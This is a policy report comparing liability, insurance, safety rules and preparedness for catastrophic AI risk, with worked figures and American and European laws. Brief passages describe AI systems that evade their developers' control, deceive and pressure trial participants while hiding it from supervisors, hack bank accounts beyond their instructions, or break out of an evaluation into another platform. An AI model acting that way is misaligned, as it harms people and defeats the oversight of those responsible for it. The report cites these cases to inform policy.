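# Policies to reduce catastrophic AI risk: developer incentives, safety research funding and emergency preparedness compared

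## Three kinds of policy and a way to compare them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, or helps someone cause, mass deaths or at least billions of dollars in damage. Governments have three main ways to lower it. They can change what AI developers gain or lose by their safety choices, for instance by making them pay for harm or fining those who skip safety tests. They can fund research that makes safety measures possible or cheaper. And they can prepare for incidents, so that the damage stays small and people recover from it. Others argue that these measures do too little unless governments also limit the pace of AI development.

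Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, states have acted before Congress. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), California's law on these companies took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Members of Congress had proposed mandatory national rules, but Congress had not passed any by late November 2026.

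### What counts as a catastrophe

California's law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, contains a detailed definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, gives the wording. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

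- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does harm from the federal government's lawful activity.

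The figure of 50 is a drafting choice, and legislators changed it. An earlier version of California's bill, which State Assembly staff analysed, set the threshold at 100 people. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured in New York's act. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York then adopted California's "more than 50". Both states kept the $1 billion figure.

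Researchers often use "catastrophic" to mean much greater harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its examples of catastrophic harm include more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, and the financial threshold is 100 times California's. An incident that killed 60 people would pass California's test, but on the study's five-step scale it would rank as "substantial" (1 to 99 casualties), two steps below "catastrophic". The step between them, "severe", reaches up to a million deaths.

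The two definitions also trade lives against money at very different rates. California's legislators equated 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million each, while the Delphi scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 each. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that some panellists may have concentrated on one type, perhaps because money is easy to count. The panel also rated whole domains of risk over five years, including the concentration of power, which may never meet California's test because it need not involve any single incident. The Delphi percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often events covered by SB 53 might happen. Events just over California's threshold should be much more likely than those that meet the Delphi threshold.

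Such an event can come about by three routes:

- Misuse: someone intends harm, and an AI system helps them do it.
- Accident: nobody intends harm, but a system fails or someone uses it in a way that goes wrong.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside anyone's control, and regaining control is hard or impossible.

The routes to catastrophe can start from the same capability. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous if a criminal or a careless company controls it, and perhaps also if no one does.

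### Why developers may do too little

Two market failures underlie the debate. One is an externality, a harm that an activity causes to people other than those who choose it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of AI coding tools in a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. If a tool produces code with a security flaw, the programmer who uses it suffers a little because the software is worse. The people who later run that software suffer most, though they never chose the tool or dealt with the company that made it.

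They will also struggle to recover their losses, and Kolt gives three reasons. The harm reaches them indirectly, so it is hard to hold the tool's developer responsible, especially when the programmer should have checked the code. Each victim may lose only a little, so few have reason to sue, although the total is large. In the worst cases, no single company or insurer could cover the damage. Kolt concludes that developers bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause, and that the gap is widest for rare, extreme events. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that spends more on safety, or holds a product back, may lose ground to one that does not.

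Some invented figures illustrate how the externality distorts a developer's decision. Suppose another round of testing would cost the developer $50 million and reduce the expected harm to the public by $200 million, a net benefit to society of $150 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, testing would save it only $20 million, so a company that considers only its own finances would skip it.

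The other failure concerns knowledge. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Take five developers, again with invented figures, and assume that the courts make each of them pay in full for any harm it causes. A new method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models would cost $50 million to develop and would save each company $20 million in expected losses, or $100 million in total. No company gains enough to pay for the work alone, and each does better if another pays and publishes. They could share the cost, though each would still be tempted to let the others pay. A company could also keep the method secret, which would protect its investment but leave its rivals' models as dangerous as before.

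MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the summary page of the Delphi study, makes the related point that everyone benefits from safety, while a developer that slows down to invest in it puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. That argument combines the two failures, but separating them helps when choosing a policy. Making developers pay for harm would fix the first example above but not the second. Funding research would produce the detection method, but a developer might still decline to use it. Kolt expects this reluctance where a safety mechanism makes a product perform worse or earn less. He also allows that customers might demand safer tools and developers might not know how to build them.

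Preparedness has a different rationale, which would hold even if both markets worked well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, observes that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious adverse outcome. Preparedness is needed to deal with the outcomes that still occur.

### Sorting the instruments

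In this report, incentive regulation means any law or policy that changes what a developer gains or loses by its safety choices. It includes liability for harm, insurance requirements, rules with penalties, and rewards for good practice. These policies act on a developer's decisions about whether to train a model, how thoroughly to test it, and whether and to whom to release it. (In economics, the term usually refers more narrowly to a way of controlling utility prices, in which the regulator sets a price ceiling and lets the company keep part of what it saves by cutting costs.)

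Safety research adds to what people know about problems such as how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, how to test them for dangers, and how to protect society from their misuse. Governments can fund it through grants, government laboratories or shared computing facilities.

Emergency preparedness deals with what happens after an incident. It consists of the plans, legal powers, trained staff and equipment that a government readies in advance to detect trouble, contain it and recover. It is closely tied to resilience, which is society's ability to absorb an incident with less harm because, for example, hospitals back up their records or the state stockpiles medicine.

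A policy can affect behaviour before it visibly operates. A court awards damages after the harm, sometimes years after, but the prospect of paying them influences the developer earlier, when it decides how careful to be. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about penalties for people who use AI harmfully. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In its example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's files (first harm), and sells the contents to a hostile state, which costs lives (wider damage). Regulation of developers' incentives works mainly on the first two steps. Staff training and tight access to sensitive files work between the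 use and the first harm, and preparedness in the narrower sense works after the first harm. Research can help anywhere along the path, depending on its subject.

Actual laws mix these kinds of policy. SB 53 is incentive regulation because it carries civil penalties, but it also supports emergency preparedness. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the benefit of this reporting comes in the emergency response. The law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which is the nearest it comes to funding research.

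A newer Californian package is even more mixed. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, which would both affect developers' choices. It would gain authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, which is a preparedness measure. It would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This last proposal fits none of the three kinds because it limits development itself.

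### The layered model

Instruments that act at different points need a common measure before anyone can compare them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, supply a simple one. Writing at the University of Oxford about extinction from any cause, they describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops one that has started from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a recovery. A risk has to get past all three layers, so the probability of extinction from it is a product:

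p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. If it does, g is the chance that the catastrophe gets past the response and becomes global. If the catastrophe becomes global, e is the chance that it ends in extinction.

Most AI policy deals with events far short of extinction. The same arithmetic applies to these events if the three factors are the chance that a dangerous event begins, the chance that the response then fails, and the chance that society cannot absorb the consequences. The figures below are invented and cover one kind of AI incident over ten years.

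| | Event begins | Response fails | Society cannot absorb it | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 20% | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| Halve the first factor | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Halve the second factor | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| Halve the third factor | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, but equal cuts in percentage points have different effects depending on the factor. Taking ten points off only the first, second or third factor would leave a risk of 2%, 3.2% or 3%, respectively. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should spend money where it buys the most halvings.

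Incentive regulation mainly affects the first factor, and preparedness mainly affects the other two. Research could lower any of the three. For example, better tests of models before release lower the first, and faster detection of attacks lowers the second.

Policy can barely change some factors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Once it strikes, hardly anything can keep the disaster from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. AI risks also differ in how much a response can achieve. An engineered pathogen released by terrorists spreads in stages, and each stage is a chance to intervene. There are far fewer chances in the paper's own AI scenario, in which a system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its aims. If the response is almost certain to fail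 in that scenario, extra response staff would do very little to reduce that risk, however useful they are against the pathogen. A single ranking of the three kinds of policy for all AI risks is therefore hard to defend.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, favour a mixture. Once a funder has paid for the cheapest improvements in one layer, another layer offers better value, so a large budget ends up spread over all three. A small budget may run out before that point.

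A serious limit of the model, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not consider how the layers interact. Multiplying the factors is valid because g and e are conditional probabilities, but the assumption that a policy changes only one factor can fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention one way this could happen. Heavier blame for creating a risk should make people more careful, but it also gives them a motive to hide problems, which weakens the response.

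Selection is another way, and the invented figures can illustrate an extreme case. Suppose that an event has a 20% chance of beginning, that responders would contain half of such events, and that a new safety rule prevents all the containable events and none of the others. The chance that an event begins falls to 10%, but the response now fails every time, so the product is still 4% (10% × 100% × 40%).

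## The case for making developers pay for harm: liability and insurance

If AI developers had to pay for all the harm their systems cause, they would have reason to find the cheapest ways of preventing it, and regulators would not need to know what those were. This is the core of the case for liability, which the law professor Gabriel Weil develops in detail in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that lawsuits should be the main instrument of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps.

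Weil's argument depends on the fact that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't write a list of steps that would do it. A regulator can require practices that already exist, but it has few means of making companies search for better ones. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a developer that thinks releasing a model now carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, and that expects better tools for inspecting models in six months. He wants that developer to wait, as it would if it owned the world and stood to lose it.

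A tax is the usual remedy for harm to outsiders. It suits carbon emissions because governments can measure what a factory emits and estimate the harm per tonne, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil doesn't propose a tax for AI because it would require estimating how much risk each company's model adds, which is very hard. But when an AI system does harm, the victims can often trace it to a developer.

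### What negligence law already requires

American tort law, under which people sue over injuries other than broken contracts, already applies to AI companies. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe three cases in which a careless developer could plausibly be liable today:

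- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A company releases a model without proper safeguards or checks for misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

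The victims would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Courts consider expert opinion, safety laws and industry practice, so a developer that skips a common safety measure would have a weaker defense. The criminal's worm is the hardest of these cases. Courts sometimes excuse a manufacturer when someone else misuses its product in a way it could not foresee, and states have disagreed about gun makers' liability for shootings. AI companies would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many have publicly acknowledged the possibility.

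Weil finds this law too weak in two ways. Victims must prove fault by showing that the developer failed to do something a careful company would have done. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, its developer can follow every established practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing. The developer also has little reason to look for better practices.

His other complaint is that the worst accidents would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, which Kolt also expects. After human extinction, no lawsuit would be possible. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof, and every developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe. Liability for damages beyond what a developer could pay does nothing to deter it.

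### Strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and he thinks they could apply it to advanced AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to hesitate, because judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has been sold.

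Strict liability may also discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather have governments subsidise those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm.

Weil next proposes changing punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, normally to punish malice or recklessness. When the way a smaller accident happened suggests that it could have been much worse, he would use them to charge the developer for the catastrophe that might have happened.

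He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

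Finally, legislators would require developers to carry liability insurance, and models with more dangerous capabilities would need more cover. A developer could not release a model unless it could buy an affordable policy or persuade its investors to put up the money instead. The requirement would restrain companies whose leaders underestimate the danger, because they would pay premiums long before any trial.

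### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how large the punitive damages would have to be. Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $50 million. Assume for simplicity that victims of the catastrophe could recover nothing. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would then expect to pay 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, although the expected harm to the public is $100.5 million.

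To make up the difference, the courts have to recover $100 million on average from an accident that follows only one release in a hundred:

punitive damages = $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

Now suppose a precaution costs $30 million and halves both risks. Without punitive damages, it would save the developer $250,000. With them, it would save $50.25 million, so the developer would pay for the precaution.

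In the clinical trial example, Weil does not divide the expected loss by the accident's probability. A $2 billion award would cover that loss only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a one in ten chance, the award would have to be $20 billion.

An award of $10 billion would be 200 times the victims' loss. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples because of the constitutional right to due process, and that malice or recklessness would be hard to prove in most AI cases. He believes state courts and legislators both have the power to change the doctrine. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, is more doubtful, warning in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the awards might be unconstitutional and that the change would affect all of tort law.

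The developer must also be able to pay. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the award would have to be $100 billion, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $1 trillion. If courts could collect at most $20 billion, the accident would need at least a 1 in 200 chance, 500 times that of the catastrophe. The scheme therefore depends on catastrophic flaws first causing accidents that are much more common and much less harmful.

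### Suppressed warnings and unknown probabilities

Punitive damages could also encourage developers to take the wrong precautions. Another $30 million measure might halve the chance of the smaller accident but do nothing about the catastrophe, such as a filter that catches clumsy misbehaviour but misses the well-planned kind. If the award stayed at $10 billion, the measure would save the developer the same $50.25 million, while the public would gain only $250,000. Everyone else would also see fewer accidents that could alert them to the flaw. A court could remove this saving by doubling the award, but only if it knew that the accident had become half as likely.

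Weil replies that punitive damages should depend on the type of accident. He would set them higher when the measures that prevent that type of accident would also do more to reduce catastrophic risk. This would weaken the incentive for cosmetic fixes, but it would also concentrate the damages on fewer accidents, so the award for each would have to be larger. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing them leave the catastrophic risk in place, but he sees no strong reason to expect either.

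Another difficulty is that juries would have to base damages on probabilities that nobody can measure. In the worked example, a jury that believed the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 would award $100 billion, while one that believed it was 1 in a million would award $1 billion. Weil answers that every policy against AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury decides after a failure has revealed something about the system. He also thinks juries don't need to be precise, because if their errors are random, the developer will still expect to pay about the right amount.

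The comparison with other policies is only partly convincing. A rule that requires a safety test may be worth having whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but a punitive award rises or falls in proportion to the estimate. Random errors may average out, but a consistent bias would be very hard to detect, because catastrophes are too rare to check the estimates against. Trout also fears that the signal to developers would be so noisy that they might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety work.

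The courts are also slow. A tort claim can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before a judgment could clarify the law. Weil accepts this and wants legislators to set the rules before anyone sues, so that developers know what to expect.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance replaces a large, uncertain cost with a regular premium. If the premium falls when a developer takes more care, the developer has a reason to prevent even losses too large for it to pay. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to prevent losses that its insurer will cover. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's checks and pricing reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

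Trout (2025) tries to establish when insurance works as a form of regulation in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research.

He first asks whether frontier developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most any company can insure. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon certainly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to by raising more capital. Both have become much more valuable since then. To his surprise, he concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem at this scale.

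He thinks other distortions matter at least as much. Besides the public-good problem in safety research, companies racing for customers neglect rare dangers because preventing them wins few sales. One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that moves fastest is also likely to underestimate the risk most. An insurer doesn't have to win the race, and it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

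According to Trout, insurers do most to reduce harm under these conditions:

- A few large customers account for most of the possible losses. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than others.
- The insurer specialises in one industry, or is a mutual, which its customers own.
- The insurer has few competitors, which would otherwise benefit from its safety work without paying for it.
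- Liability is strict and clear, so that preventing harm is a better way to avoid claims than legal manoeuvring.

Cyber insurers have reduced claims in a way that makes future attacks more likely. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that these insurers have helped companies hire lawyers who conceal damaging information about security failures.

For AI, Trout recommends requiring only the few companies at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, including those involving weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner. Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million voluntarily. He wants governments to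 encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers pool their funds if developers don't form one. He expects little from a requirement that covers many companies, demands only about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes.

Insurers may not be able to price the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on criteria from the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner, including that losses occur at random, that insurers can assess their likelihood and severity, and that the largest possible loss is limited. Catastrophic AI risk does poorly on the last two. Trout's own case studies suggest that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data, but miss dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, standard American commercial policies typically covered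 terrorism at no extra charge.

Private insurers' capacity is also limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that they could cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and that larger losses are almost uninsurable. The losses in the worked example are hundreds of times larger than the amount insurers could cover.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

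Both sides cite nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1950s American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, made clear who would be liable, and provided government cover for losses above the insured amount. The Act caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Since 1975 every reactor operator has also had to contribute after a serious accident at any plant, and by 2024 the total available was roughly $16 billion.

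European countries use a similar arrangement with smaller sums. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. It also notes that governments copying this arrangement for AI might disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

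Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the American system as a success. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Members of a separate industry mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

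There is also some evidence that the insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 estimate was one in 20,000, which is 50 times lower. According to Trout's later paper, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer. Their figure may partly reflect caution, since insurers charge extra when they are unsure. Accurate prices also don't prove that insurance made the plants safer, because a federal regulator was supervising them too.

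Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because a cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this is acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the extreme risk themselves. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits what they can pay anyway. He suggests that raising a cap far beyond, say, $200 billion would make companies scale back their work rather than take more care. People who think developers are moving too fast might consider that a benefit.

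### Evidence from other fields

Trout cites two studies of what happens when polluters can no longer avoid paying for the damage they cause. In one, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state introduced an insurance requirement that made it harder to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small producers cut output and did substantially less environmental damage, while most large ones hardly changed. The theory predicts this difference because large companies could already pay. The result also suggests that a similar requirement would have little effect on the richest AI developers unless it covered losses that even they could not pay.

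*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. One state closed a public fund that paid for clean-ups, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. The study compares two ways of paying for damage, so it is better evidence about pricing by risk than about liability itself.

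Other results are weaker. Trout reports that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer, though they were safer than average to begin with. States that replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault compensation have not clearly had more accidents, which weakens the case that the threat of a lawsuit makes drivers careful. Liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, perhaps because customers already avoid dangerous products. Some studies find that insurance makes companies less careful about small, frequent pollution.

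The best evidence for liability therefore comes from cases where the victims are outsiders and the losses could exceed what the company owns. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description. But oil spills and leaking tanks happen often enough for owners to learn from them and insurers to count them. It is unclear how much of liability's effect would carry over to events that have never happened.

### Government indemnity priced by risk

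Trout proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government covers losses that private insurers can't and charges developers a fee for each large training run. In the worked example, the fee would be $100 million, equal to the expected punitive damages. Developers would pay it in advance, so the scheme would not depend on a smaller accident happening first.

Setting the fee is the hard part. Trout would have a government agency estimate the cost of various disasters, then regularly survey experts on how likely each one is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Most of the experts would be independent, but developers would also take part. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method gives higher rewards to answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, so experts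 who expect most others to be honest do best by being honest too. To stop developers from understating the danger, the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

The method gives experts a reason to answer honestly, but honest experts can still be wrong, and Trout himself says it needs more testing. He criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it carefully. His own scheme would have the same fault if the fees depended only on computing power, since careful and careless developers would pay the same. For the fees to reward care, the surveyed experts would have to assess each company's safety measures.

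He would spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. So much of the money would return to the industry, but the fee would still discourage risky training runs.

### Bills and directives

No American law comes close to Weil's proposal. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Congress has not passed it. A bill in the Rhode Island Senate the same year would go further by imposing strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the system. Neither bill would make developers pay for narrowly avoided catastrophes.

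The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. The European Union has also revised its product liability rules to cover software, and member states must apply them to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

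### What liability and insurance leave out

Liability would not deter many of the people who might cause an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon and doesn't expect to pay damages. Holding the developer liable gives it a reason to build better safeguards, but insurers struggle to price crime, and a company may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model. Weil accepts that developers may need both prescriptive rules and direct government help with security to address that danger.

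He also accepts that tort law does not suit harms spread thinly across society, such as disinformation or election interference. It also fails to cover some indirect harms. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Victims could plausibly sue if terrorists adapted the model to build a weapon. But no court would hold the company responsible if a rival learned from the model, felt pressure to move faster and then caused a disaster.

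Developers in other countries may be beyond the reach of courts in the victims' country. Weil suggests a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's tort judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. If governments took over their leading AI companies, private lawsuits would become much less effective.

In the most extreme case, an AI system kills everyone without warning. Compensation would come too late, and courts would have had no earlier accident for which to award punitive damages. Only a charge in advance, such as a compulsory premium or an indemnity fee, could affect the developer's decision, and its size would depend entirely on someone's estimate of the risk.

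## The case for safety rules backed by penalties and rewards

Liability does little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt before it pays damages, or when a catastrophe would leave nobody to sue. A safety rule can work in both cases because it applies before any harm occurs. For example, the government can fine a developer for skipping a required test before the model has hurt anyone.

Fines for breaking safety rules can deter companies that could never pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a start-up worth $100 million is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a test that removes the danger. Now suppose a law requires the test and inspectors catch half of the companies that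 skip it. Any fine above $4 million, which the start-up could afford, makes testing cheaper than skipping the test. The expected fine only has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, which is usually far less than the cost of a catastrophe.

Somebody has to know which test to require, as Weil points out. American legislators have mostly avoided this difficulty by making developers write their own safety plans and then holding them to those plans. Stronger laws let outsiders inspect the company, and the strongest let a government stop a model.

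### From published plans to blocked models

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier-model developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, what results would make it act, and how it protects its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. If it makes a material change to the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

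This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still chooses what to promise. One company might promise to delay any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". Only the first company could clearly break its promise, so the law gives companies a reason to make vague ones.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set a minimum. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on what the plans must contain, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

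The government learns from incident reports what went wrong in practice. New York will require them within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would make the theft itself reportable.

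Safety rules can also leave a gap around testing. One House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have applied in July 2026, when an agent built on OpenAI's models started inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

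Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it protects only those whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, not an engineer on another team who notices a problem. Utah's HB 286 would have let whistleblowers sue. It died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

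The FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves out the protection from retaliation that was in its earlier draft. In June 2026, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described this protection as one of the draft's main safety requirements. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, considers the omission odd because the government would still accept confidential reports from the public. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop the employer from firing them for it.

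Audits don't depend on an employee taking that risk. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, or whether the plan was adequate. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to have their compliance checked every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. This organisation would have continuing access to the company's unredacted records and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

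The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $5 billion in benefits. The model would pass if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, but fail if the chance were 1 in 100, an expected loss of $10 billion. Nobody can measure such probabilities, so verifiers would face the same problem as the juries in Weil's scheme.

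Illinois will have yearly audits under SB 315. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models.

The most forceful power is to block a model. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or order the recall of a general-purpose model in the European Union. SB 53 gives California no such power, though Newsom's November package would add an emergency shutdown. Blocking a model also withholds its benefits. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) similarly argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade useful ones. For example, a model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders.

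### What a breach costs

The laws with fines differ most in how they set the maximum.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
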